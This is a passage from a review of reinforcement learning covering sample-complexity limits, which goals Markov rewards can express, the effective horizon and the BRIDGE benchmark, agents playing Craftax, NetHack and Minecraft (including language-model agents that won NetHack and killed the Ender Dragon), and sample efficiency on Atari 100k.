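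Learning is much easier in a deterministic environment because each observed return gives an exact equation for the weights, and d independent equations determine them. An algorithm from 2013 makes at most d mistakes in such an environment, however many episodes it plays. Wang and colleagues also found that an agent does not need a simulator if the best action is better than the others by a clear margin and the outcomes do not vary too much.

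Requiring every policy's values to be linear is a strong condition, but weakening it can make learning computationally hard. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assumed linear values for a large set of policies instead of all of them, and asked the agent only to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set. They proved that, for one natural set of policies, no algorithm can do this in polynomial time unless P = NP. For another, the time required is close to exponential, under the same assumption that Kane and colleagues used. Both results hold even when the agent has a simulator.

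Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, offer a general account of what separates the easy cases from the hard ones. An agent starts with a guess about its environment and chooses a policy, possibly at random. An imaginary opponent then picks the true environment, from a known set of possibilities, to make this quantity as large as possible:

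(return lost by not using the best policy) − c × (difference between the data and what the guess predicted)

The constant c sets how much weight the agent gives to information. If the agent can always keep the quantity small, then any policy that loses a lot of reward also produces surprising data, which the agent can use to correct its guess. Otherwise, the agent may keep losing reward without getting any evidence of what it is doing wrong, as when only one action in 10¹⁵ is right. Foster and colleagues call the value of this game the Decision-Estimation Coefficient. They proved that it limits how well any algorithm can do, and they gave an algorithm that comes close to the limit when the agent learns a model of the environment. For linear action values, the coefficient implies that the amount of data needed is about 2^d in general and about d when nothing is random.

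These lower bounds apply to every possible learner, including the human brain, so they cannot show that the algorithm Byrnes describes is impossible, or that today's algorithms are worse than they need to be. The theorems also do not identify which real-world regularities a learner could exploit. It is hard to check whether any of the conditions in the table holds for a business or a city.

### Goals that no reward expresses

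So far we have taken the reward function as given. But some goals cannot be expressed by the usual kind of reward function, which depends only on the current state and action.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way around a block, in either direction. If going clockwise and going anticlockwise both earn the highest possible return, then both moves are equally good on every square, so a robot that shuffles back and forth does just as well. To prevent this, the reward would need to depend on which way the robot was already going, which it could do if the state included the robot's last move. Abel and colleagues found similar failures when the task is a ranking of policies or of whole episodes. They also devised a procedure that can work out, for any finite environment and task, whether a suitable reward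 exists, and construct one if it does.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any policy that picks one definite action in each state, there is a reward that makes that policy the best. For example, the reward could be 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do. The limits they prove are about ranking all policies correctly. They care about the ranking because an agent in a complex environment will rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to favour the better of two imperfect ones.

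By this stricter standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which supports part of Vamplew and colleagues' objection to *Reward is enough*. For example, a single reward cannot rank policies by whichever objective they serve worst. It also generally cannot express caution, such as preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5. Skalse and Abate proved that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no new reward function can reproduce the kind of caution that comes from giving high returns less weight. Goals about what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start", usually have no equivalent reward either.

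Other goals are easy to state, but no algorithm can guarantee that it will learn them. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2022) considers goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The paper proves that an algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite amount of experience only if a fixed number of steps is enough to tell whether the agent has met the goal. Keeping a pole upright for the next 1,000 steps meets this condition, but keeping it upright forever does not, because the pole could always fall later.

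The reason is that tiny errors add up over an endless future. Suppose one way of balancing the pole never fails, and another fails with a probability of one in a million at each step. A thousand trials will almost certainly not reveal the difference, yet the first method keeps the pole up for ever and the second is certain to drop it eventually. But with a reward of 1 for each upright step and a discount factor of 0.99, the two methods are worth 100 and about 99.99, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. Yang generalised this idea by showing that an algorithm can be guaranteed to learn a goal if the goal is computable and the distant future has little effect on the score. Discounted rewards meet both conditions.

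### Learning from random play

Worst-case theory predicts that agents exploring at random will usually fail, but such agents have learned to play many games. Laidlaw and colleagues investigated why and found that the results of random play are often enough to identify the best actions.

The nine-square grid shows how this works. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no limit on the length of an episode, an agent that always moves at random can expect these returns:

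| | Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.20 (start) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Bottom | 0.31 | 0.51 | goal |

The random policy's values are much lower than the best policy's, which range from 0.729 to 1, but they also rise towards the goal. An agent that acts greedily on them, always stepping to the neighbouring square with the highest value, takes a shortest route.

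Acting greedily on the random policy's values no longer works with the coin, worth 0.5, in the top-right corner. The agent moves to the top-middle square and then to the coin, because random play from the centre square is worth only 0.40. It avoids this mistake if it considers every sequence of three moves before assuming random play. From the top-middle square, it then finds that moving down, right and down reaches the goal for a return of 0.81, so it ignores the coin.

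Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works as follows:

1. For each possible first move, play m episodes that begin with that move and continue at random.
2. Average the returns, and keep the first move with the highest average.
3. Repeat the process for the second move, then the third, and so on to the end of the episode, always starting with the moves already chosen.

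If looking one move ahead is not enough, GORP tries every sequence of k moves before the random play begins, and keeps the first move of the best sequence. It needs T² × Aᵏ × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues define the effective horizon, H, so that this total equals T² × Aᴴ:

H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest value of H, over all choices of k and m, that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding the best policy. On the original grid, k = 1 and m = 100 are enough, so the effective horizon is at most 1 + log₄ 100, or about 4.3, although an episode lasts up to 20 steps. The number of steps GORP needs grows exponentially only with the effective horizon, not with the length of the episode.

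The effective horizon depends heavily on the reward. If only one sequence of moves earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. If every correct move earns 1, the effective horizon hardly grows with the length of the episode. It stays just as short if the agent receives all of those rewards together at the end, because random play still receives them when each episode ends. In environments without randomness, a long delay is therefore much less of a problem than an all-or-nothing reward.

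Byrnes's example of a $1 billion account combines both problems. Random business decisions would almost never reach $1 billion, so the average return would be almost zero whatever the first decision was. A reward equal to the final balance would arrive just as late, but its average would differ between a bad first decision and a worse one.

An early reward can also distract the agent, as the coin did. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an environment in which one first move gives an immediate reward of 0.75, while a single full-length sequence of moves gives a reward of 1. An agent that acts greedily finds the larger reward only if it looks ahead to the end of the episode.

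### Predicting success in 155 environments

To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 environments without randomness. It consists of shortened versions of 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 small grid puzzles. For each one, a program listed every state, sometimes tens of millions of them, and the result of every action. The researchers could then calculate exactly both the best policy and the values of the random policy.

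They trained PPO on each environment for 5 million steps. It found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155:

| | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting greedily on the random policy's values is optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Acting greedily on the random policy's values is not optimal | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the environments where random play is enough to identify the best actions, and in 29 per cent of the others. In that 29 per cent, looking a few moves ahead before playing randomly was enough to identify them. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, found an optimal policy in 117 of the 155 environments, but GORP needed fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the 155.

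The effective horizon was also a good predictor of how much experience PPO needed. Among the environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 31, and those of the worst-case formula by a factor of 72 billion. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game *Freeway*, for example, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which lowers the estimate to about 180 million, and both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

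In 86 per cent of the environments, a simple cut-off on the effective horizon correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. Always predicting success would have been correct in 61 per cent.

GORP can also explore with a pretrained policy instead of random moves. In 82 of the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO from pretrained policies, some of which were trained on human play, and recalculated the effective horizon using those policies. The recalculated horizon predicted how much pretraining would help. An environment's difficulty therefore depends on the starting policy, since the same sparse reward may be out of reach for random play but easy to find for an agent that already behaves sensibly. The effective horizon predicted the benefit of reward shaping less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

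These results fit Byrnes's view that the famous successes of reinforcement learning came on problems that do not require the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. In most of the environments that PPO solved, an agent could have found the best policy by playing at random and noting which moves turned out better. However, the episodes in BRIDGE last only 10 to 200 steps, partly because longer ones would have too many states to list. Most of its environments also come from popular benchmarks, which researchers may have adopted because existing algorithms could make some progress on them. BRIDGE provides little evidence about long games such as Go, where programs search many moves ahead.

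The effective horizon is also hard to use for forecasting, because calculating it exactly requires a full list of states, and anyone who has that list can work out the best policy directly. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) reports that the horizon is difficult to compute exactly even in small environments, and estimates it by simulation in randomly generated environments with at most 122 states.

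### Adding chance

GORP learns a fixed list of moves, which does not work if the same moves can lead to different places. In a follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the BRIDGE environments unpredictable by adding a 25 per cent chance at each step that the agent would repeat its previous action. In more than half of these environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return.

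They also replaced GORP with an algorithm called SQIRL. It still explores by acting at random, but it trains a neural network to predict returns across all the states it has visited, rather than averaging returns from a single state. To look further ahead, it applies up to four rounds of updates like those in Q-learning. The researchers proved that the amount of experience it needs grows exponentially only with a version of the effective horizon, if the network predicts well on states similar to those it trained on. Neural networks usually meet this condition, whereas much of the earlier theory covered only simple functions such as weighted sums.

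With 5 million steps in each environment, PPO solved 96 of the 155, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed correlated more strongly with the number PPO needed (0.83) than DQN's did (0.48). SQIRL also performed about as well as PPO and DQN in full-length Atari games.

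The researchers helped SQIRL by searching for the best look-ahead and number of episodes separately for each environment, and they do not present it as a practical replacement for PPO. PPO or DQN also solved some environments that SQIRL did not. PPO and DQN explore with a policy that improves as they learn, while SQIRL always explores with random moves from the point it has reached. This may explain some of the difference, since an improving policy can reach rewards that random moves would miss.

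## How far do agents get in the hardest games, and how much is prior knowledge?

Games have been the main test of reinforcement learning since 2013, when DeepMind trained DQN to play Atari games from screen pixels. By 2020, a DeepMind agent had passed a human benchmark score on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. In Go, AlphaGo first learned from human games and then beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaZero later played better without learning from human games. In the strategy game StarCraft II, AlphaStar started by imitating recordings of human matches and reached the top league in 2019.

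Craftax, NetHack and Minecraft are hard because they generate a new world for each game, so an agent can't memorise a route, and because a single game can last many thousands of steps. Agents trained from scratch have made real progress in all three, but the only complete wins, in NetHack and Minecraft, came from systems that started with a great deal of knowledge.

### Craftax

A Craftax player descends through nine floors of increasingly dangerous enemies while gathering materials, making tools and armour, and learning spells. The game has 67 achievements, and each gives a reward the first time the agent unlocks it in an episode. In November 2025, according to *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), the best agent averaged 18 per cent of the maximum reward. In February 2026, *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reported that no trained algorithm was known to have got past the fourth floor.

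*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, September 2026) describes an agent that achieved a return of 162, or 71 per cent of the maximum. The agent started from random weights and trained with PPO for 20 billion steps. Its network had 14 million weights and included an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next. The agent learned to make armour and cast fireballs, and it fought its way down to the fire realm on level 6.

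Cornelisse also measured how many achievements an untrained agent unlocks by chance. A randomly initialised network played 1,000 episodes of up to 10,000 steps each and unlocked 14 of the 67 at least once. It often woke up from sleep, placed a plant or made a wooden pickaxe. It placed a stone in about 1 per cent of episodes and entered the dungeon in 0.4 per cent.

PPO can still learn many of those 53, because achievements build on one another. An agent that reliably makes a pickaxe will start to hit stone by chance, and once it reliably collects stone, it can come across the achievements that require stone. Learning depends on how likely the current policy is to come across the next reward, which Cornelisse calls reachability. That likelihood changes as the policy improves.

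A long run also gives an agent more chances to learn from rare successes. Suppose random play unlocks an achievement in one episode in 10,000. A test of 1,000 episodes would probably miss it, but 20 billion steps make up 2 million episodes of 10,000 steps, in which random play would unlock it about 200 times. The Craftax runs by Nishimori and colleagues lasted a billion steps and reached about 12 per cent at best. Cornelisse's run was 20 times as long, though we can't tell from the final score alone how much was due to the extra experience and how much to the network or its settings.

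The agent still missed 29 per cent of the return, including whatever it could have earned on the last two levels, where the final boss is. Cornelisse gives two reasons the game is difficult. Preparing for the dungeon is risky, because an agent is exposed to monsters while it stays on the surface to gather materials for armour. An episode can also last 100,000 steps, so the decision that made a late achievement possible may have come long before it.

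Craftax's designers made the game learnable by rewarding so many intermediate achievements. *ARM-FM* (2025) tested PPO without such rewards in Craftium, a Minecraft-like world. The only reward was for mining a diamond, which requires gathering wood, stone and iron first. Plain PPO made almost no progress. The researchers then had a language model write a "reward machine", a small program that tracks the agent's progress and adds rewards along the way. With it, PPO consistently learned the whole sequence. The learning algorithm stayed the same, and all the added knowledge was in the reward. An agent can start from random weights and still depend heavily on knowledge of the task from people or from models trained on human text.

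### NetHack from scratch

NetHack, first released in 1987, draws its dungeon in text characters on a terminal. To win, the player has to descend more than 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest at the bottom, carry it back to the top and offer it to a god on the Astral Plane. Players call this ascending. Death ends the game for good, and the next attempt begins in a new dungeon. People often need years to win for the first time, even with the NetHack wiki, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

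In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (April 2026), Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues reported training agents on NetHack for 40 billion steps. The main reward was for revealing new parts of the map. NetHack's own score is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can keep raising it by killing weak monsters on the first level. The map is finite, so an agent that fully maximised the exploration reward would have to reach the final level. The researchers chose four other rewards: for going back up a level, wearing better armour, eating, and gaining experience, mostly from fights.

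Their method uses a controller and a lower policy. The controller gives each of the five rewards one of three weights, which allows up to 3⁵ = 243 mixtures. It also chooses how long to keep each mixture, from 1 to 128 steps. The lower policy picks the individual keystrokes and learns to maximise the current mixture. The controller learns only from the exploration reward, but by changing the mixture it can favour food when the agent is hungry and exploration once the agent has eaten.

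The new method learned more slowly than its rivals at first, but it overtook them after about 5 billion steps and ended with a higher return. The agents also differed in where they went. Ordinary PPO entered the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on one of levels 2 to 4, in fewer than half of its episodes. Matthews and colleagues think it had learned always to go down and so never turned back after missing the entrance. Only the new method often reached both the Mines and the Oracle, who lives on one of levels 5 to 9 of the main dungeon. It found the Sokoban branch, which starts with an upward staircase one level below the Oracle, about twice as often as the next best agent. All of these places are in roughly the first fifth of the dungeon.

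Runs of this size take a long time but can be done on one machine. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), 30 billion steps of NetHack took about 14 days on a machine with one GPU and 48 CPUs, or about 25,000 steps a second.

Successful human games last between 10,000 and 100,000 turns, so an agent gives little weight to distant rewards unless its discount factor is very high. Matthews and colleagues tested different discount factors in runs of 8 billion steps. PPO's return rose as they raised the factor to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values, probably because its estimates of the return became too noisy. Even at 0.9995, the most distant rewards in a whole game had almost no influence on the best version of PPO.

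Matthews and colleagues conclude that their hierarchical method benefited from better exploration rather than from reasoning over longer periods, even though its controller makes fewer and longer decisions. Changing the controller's discount factor made little difference. With a factor close to 0.99, which halves a reward's weight about every 69 steps, and the lower policy's factor kept at 0.999, the method still beat PPO at 0.9995. Switching between mixtures of rewards makes the agent behave in more varied ways, so it finds more. Adding rewards, from two up to five, generally helped their method but made an earlier method, which follows one reward at a time, worse.

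This is the strongest result on NetHack from scratch in these comparisons, but it shows only part of what Byrnes asks for. The agent combines shorter behaviours into longer ones. However, people who knew that food and armour matter in NetHack chose the shorter behaviours, and the experiments give little evidence that the controller plans far ahead.

### Training language models on NetHack's score

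Language models learn from their training text that food and armour matter. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested how much such knowledge helps, first without any further training. They had 14 models play NetHack either with individual game commands or with a library of 78 skills, short hand-written programs for tasks such as exploring, fighting and escaping. On a scale of progress derived from human games, the models averaged 0.69 per cent with commands and 1.98 per cent with skills. GPT-5, the best of them, reached level 4 in 84 per cent of games with skills and in 3 per cent with commands.

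They then used PPO to adjust the weights of two small models, with the change in NetHack's score as the reward. These are the results for one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B:

| | Average score | Average deepest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands, before training | 36 | 1.17 |
| Commands, after training | 335 | 1.54 |
| Skills, before training | 216 | 2.45 |
| Skills, after training | 675 | 5.51 |
| Skills, after imitation and then training | 1,016 | 5.86 |

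For the last row, the model first imitated 1,024 games played by a larger model, Gemma-4-31B. Training on the score raised it considerably in every version, so reinforcement learning did increase the reward it was given. With commands alone, however, the score rose ninefold but the model got hardly any deeper into the dungeon. The untrained model with skills got deeper than the trained model without them, so the skills improved depth more than the training did.

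Adding knowledge improved the result each time, but even the best version scored only 5.25 per cent on the progress scale. Cupiał and colleagues say their agents do not come close to solving the game.

### The first win by a language model

On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack in 37,140 game turns, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on the Hardfought server (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). Kenny, who set up the attempt, knows of no earlier win by a language-model agent.

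In January, Kenny thought a model would need a carefully hand-built harness, the software through which it sees the game and acts in it. Astra instead built its own, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness showed the terminal with some added structure and let the model send several actions at once. Helper programs handled the tedious parts, and the model kept its memory in files instead of one long conversation. Astra could also consult reference material while playing, including NetHack's source code, which contains every rule of the game. Serious human players often study the source code too.

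Astra nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third. Its three games can't be directly compared with the other agent's 40 billion steps to judge sample efficiency, because those steps include learning basic concepts, such as what a door is. Astra already knew what people have written about NetHack and could look up the rest.

Kenny points out that knowledge alone doesn't win the game. A model can explain a monster's powers and then fail to use that knowledge when it plays. GPT-5 was presumably trained on much the same material as its successor, but it rarely got past the first few levels when it had to choose every command itself. The improvement must therefore come partly from applying knowledge consistently over a long game and partly from writing software to handle the routine work.

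One win in three attempts is also too little data to establish a success rate, and a Valkyrie is one of NetHack's easier characters. Better statistics exist for *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which, as in NetHack, death ends the run. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) found that the best models win more than 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at the hardest. Months earlier, such models could barely win.

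### What replaying the game allows

The software-testing company Antithesis has a much faster way to win NetHack. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that its search finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes on the seeds it solves. They say that earlier wins by bots and AI, including Astra's, were narrow and relied on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly characters.

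A seed is the number that a game's random number generator starts from. With the same seed and the same inputs, a deterministic game plays out identically, including every random outcome. Antithesis built software that makes programs repeatable like this. A search can then go back to any earlier moment, try different inputs and keep whichever branch turns out best.

This makes a large difference in a game where one mistake is fatal. Suppose a player must survive 100 dangerous moments to win, and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each. With a single life, the player survives all 100 about once in 38,000 games. A search that can return to just before each danger and vary its moves until it survives needs about 111 attempts in total, an average of 1.1 per danger.

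Replaying also changes the problem that the program solves. A player with one life needs moves that work well on average over everything that might happen. A search can choose a reckless move because it has already tried that move and got a lucky roll. It finds a path through one particular dungeon, and the same keystrokes would probably lead to an early death in a different dungeon or with different dice rolls. A policy that maximises expected return has to cope with changes in both the dungeon and the rolls.

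Laidlaw and colleagues' GORP has the same limitation because it also learns a fixed list of moves. Being able to start from any point also made Wang and colleagues' hard example easy with a simulator.

Predicting a game's random numbers gives a similar advantage. *SWAGGINZZZ*, a web page about a NetHack bot of that name, describes how a cluster of computers did this. A helper played for the first six minutes, looking for a fountain. The bot then won in about a minute, on turn 2,087. According to Ryan and colleagues, this happened in 2019 and was one of two bot wins before they began their own work in 2020. Matthews and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in 2026 that only people had ever beaten NetHack.

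The Antithesis search also depends on knowledge about the game. Ryan and colleagues describe their tool as a way to partly describe a task and let search and optimisation fill in the rest, and they say capable AI agents have used it to win in as little as 30 seconds. Replaying, like the resets in Choi and colleagues' robot training, is rarely possible outside software.

### Minecraft

Dreamer collected diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, but with intermediate rewards to guide it. Hafner and colleagues gave it a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from a log of wood to the diamond, and trained it for 100 million steps. As in Craftax, the milestones divided a long task into stages that the agent could find one at a time.

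In October 2026, four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon went much further and killed the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that the team had diamonds within two hours. The whole run took 27 hours and 14 minutes and would cost about $520 at the model's introductory price.

Each agent wrote short JavaScript programs that controlled a character through Mineflayer, a standard library for Minecraft bots, instead of looking at a screen and pressing keys. A program might make the character walk to a place and mine all the iron nearby. It then returned text with the character's position, health and belongings, or an error message, and the agent wrote the next program. The instructions named the goal but contained no strategy, roles or route. The team wrote 2,783 programs before it won.

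Some of the problems required calculation. The portal to the dragon is in an underground stronghold, and an item called an Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when thrown. One agent threw two Eyes from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and worked out where their lines of flight would cross. That point was 1.3 kilometres from the team's village and 43 metres from the portal room.

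The agents also learned during the run. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a fault in how Mineflayer crafts items and explained how to avoid it. All four agents later wrote programs containing the fix, 655 in total. They took longer to understand the dragon, which killed them 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, one agent pointed out that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. The same agent realised that they could reach the crystals by piling up dirt. The team took another four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

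Guides to *Minecraft* explain the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues say that the model knew a lot about the game from its training data. The delay is another example of Kenny's point about knowing and doing. Faldor and colleagues say that the run does not test whether the agents could play a game they had never seen.

The set-up made several things easier than they are for human players. Mineflayer reported blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and it planned walking routes. The game was on Easy difficulty, and the four characters died 605 times and came back each time. In NetHack, any one of those deaths would have ended the game. In *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*, Hawking (2026) suggests that the result is less evidence of skill at fighting dragons than of the ability to carry out a large programming project, which seems right. Faldor and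 colleagues themselves say that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

They describe a single run, so the success rate is unknown. An earlier project reported that a Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools killed the dragon on Normal difficulty. GPT-6 Astra played for 141 hours without finishing the game, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*.

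### Achieving a goal without training on a reward

Kenny and Faldor's team used already trained models for the agents that finished NetHack and *Minecraft*. While playing, the models stored what they learned in notes and code. Their weights did not change, so the agents were not trained on a reward from the game. Outsiders can't rule out that the models' earlier training included similar games. The wins show that an agent can achieve a goal stated in words, but not that an algorithm can turn a reward into a policy that maximises it.

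The difference matters because words can carry far more information than a reward. An agent has no realistic chance of finding the keypad's twenty-digit code from the reward alone, but it succeeds at once if someone tells it the code. The instruction "Defeat the Ender Dragon" gives less away, but it is enough for a model that has read about *Minecraft* to recall most of the plan. An agent given only an unexplained reward of 1 for the dragon's death would have no guidance until the dragon died.

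A better test would keep the goal secret and use a game that nobody has written about. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, comes closest. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in its own shorthand, so knowledge of particular games can't explain all of its ability, although these games are far smaller than NetHack.

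Whether this counts as maximising reward depends on the definition. Silver and colleagues judge an agent by how much reward it collects, so an agent could qualify by improving its notes instead of changing its weights. Byrnes wants an algorithm that can start from random weights, which rules out a model trained on the guides.

None of the agents below that trained on a game's reward finished the game. That doesn't show that such training is the weaker approach, because the agents being compared also use very different models. Cupiał and colleagues trained small models, and none of these experiments trained a model as capable as Astra on NetHack's reward.

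| Game and source | Starting knowledge | Feedback | Experience or cost | Result | Weights trained on the game's reward? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craftax, Cornelisse | Random weights | Rewards for 67 achievements | 20 billion steps | 71% of maximum return | Yes |
| NetHack, Matthews and colleagues | Random weights | Five hand-chosen rewards | 40 billion steps | Mines and Oracle often, Sokoban sometimes | Yes |
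| NetHack, Cupiał and colleagues | Language model, 78 skills, imitation of a larger model | Change in game score | 1,024 example games, then 264 updates | Level 5.86 on average | Yes |
| NetHack, Kenny | Language model, source code | Text from the game | Three attempts | One win | No |
| NetHack, Ryan and colleagues | Partial description of the task | Results of replayed branches | Up to five minutes per seed | Winning path on nearly 80% of seeds | No, it searches for a path |
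| *Minecraft*, Hafner and colleagues | Random weights | Rewards for 12 milestones | 100 million steps | Diamond | Yes |
| *Minecraft*, Faldor and colleagues | Language model, Mineflayer | Text from the game | 27 hours, about $520 | Ender Dragon killed | No |

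## How much experience does learning take?

Cornelisse's Craftax agent trained for 20 billion steps, and Matthews and colleagues' NetHack agents for 40 billion. At 15 actions a second, the usual rate for Atari agents, 20 billion steps would take about 42 years of non-stop play.

Sample efficiency measures only how many steps an agent needs to learn a task. Total computation also depends on how much the algorithm calculates at each step, and wall-clock time depends on how fast the environment runs and how many copies can run at once. Suppose one agent learns a task in 100,000 steps but needs 40 hours of computation, while another needs 100 million steps and finishes in two hours in a fast simulator. If the simulator is accurate enough, the second agent is the better choice. But on a robot that acts ten times a second, the first agent's steps would take just under three hours, and the second's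 nearly four months.

### Two hours of Atari

The usual test of sample efficiency is Atari 100k, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) traces to a 2020 paper by Kaiser and colleagues. An agent learns each of 26 Atari games separately, with 100,000 steps per game. Each action lasts for four frames, so the agent sees 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Researchers then put the scores from different games on a common scale:

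human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human gets 1. In *Breakout*, for example, random play scores 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so an agent with 16.1 points gets 0.5. The human scores come from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, for which a professional games tester practised each game for about two hours. The tester and the agent therefore have similar amounts of practice at the game itself, but the tester already knew how to recognise objects and predict where a ball will bounce.

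Early agents did badly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an average score of 0.35 for DER, a 2019 version of Q-learning that beat the human in two games. EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human on both mean and median score with two hours of data, according to *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021). It learns a model of the game and uses it to search ahead before each move. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) improved on both scores.

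The best recent agents that don't search ahead include EASimulus, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Observations to Events*, and the Q-learning agent that Chen and colleagues developed.

| Agent | Approach | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Search in a learned model | 1.90 | 1.16 |
| BBF (2023) | Q-learning with a large network | 2.25 | 0.92 |
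| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Search in a learned model | 2.43 | 1.29 |
| EASimulus, Peng and colleagues (January 2026) | Practice in a learned model | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Chen and colleagues (August 2026) | Q-learning with several networks | 1.80 | 1.05 |

Neither 2026 agent matches EfficientZero's mean or median from 2021. Chen and colleagues' agent beats the human in 14 of the 26 games, as many as EfficientZero did. Peng and colleagues report the best mean and median among the world models they compare. Chen and colleagues report the best median in their comparison, but BBF has a higher mean. Both comparisons leave out agents that search ahead, which need more computation per move. Recent progress on this test has therefore been mostly among agents that don't search.

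### Where the gains came from

Some of the gains came from better world models. Like Dreamer, EASimulus learns its policy entirely from imagined play. Peng and colleagues built it by training the world model of an existing agent, Simulus, to predict "events" as well as the next image. For images, an event is an unusual change in a pixel's brightness. Predicting events directs the model's learning towards a moving ball and away from a static background. This change raised the mean score from 1.61 to 1.82.

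Imagined practice is useful only where the model is accurate. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a world model trained on 427 hours of video from simulated robots and games. Its errors were concentrated in situations rare in the training data. In *Pong*, for instance, it could predict that the ball would jump back into play after a point. The researchers then used signs of such errors to choose what data to collect next, and the model adapted to new environments with as few as 50 real episodes in addition to the original 427 hours.

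Agents can also learn more from each real step by replaying it. The replay ratio is the number of network updates per environment step. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") works best with a ratio of 8. Over 100,000 steps, a ratio of 8 gives 800,000 updates instead of DQN's 25,000.

More replay does not always help. Chen and colleagues tried replay ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on four games. *Alien* and *Amidar* benefited from moderate replay, *Bank Heist* kept improving up to 8, and *Breakout* did best at a low ratio. With more replay, a few of the network's weights grew far larger than the rest, which the researchers link to a loss of plasticity. Their agent resets a layer when this imbalance passes a threshold, but the resets clearly helped in only one of the four games.

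Larger networks also need extra measures to be useful. BBF combines a large network with frequent replay, periodic resets, a penalty on large weights and an additional task of predicting its own future internal states. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tested two ways of making it about five times larger. They measured the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which a few extreme games can't distort:

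| Agent | Weights | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBF | 39 million | 0.84 | 1 |
| One wider network | 210 million | 0.72 | 14.03 times BBF's |
| Five BBF networks with averaged estimates | 195 million | 0.96 | 8.11 times BBF's |

The wider network probably overfitted the small amount of data. Five separate networks make partly different errors, so averaging their value estimates cancels some of the noise. Feigenbaum and colleagues ran all three agents with a replay ratio of 2 to save computing time, which may be why their figures are below the 1.045 that Chen and colleagues list for BBF. The agents all had the same 100,000 steps, so the extra score required more computation but no more experience.

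### What the average leaves out

EASimulus has a mean normalised score of 1.82, but it beats the human in only 12 of the 26 games. Its scores are about 8.2 in *Breakout*, 7.3 in *Boxing* and 7.0 in *Krull*. Without those three games, the mean would fall to 1.08. In eight games, it gets less than a quarter of the way from random play to the human score.

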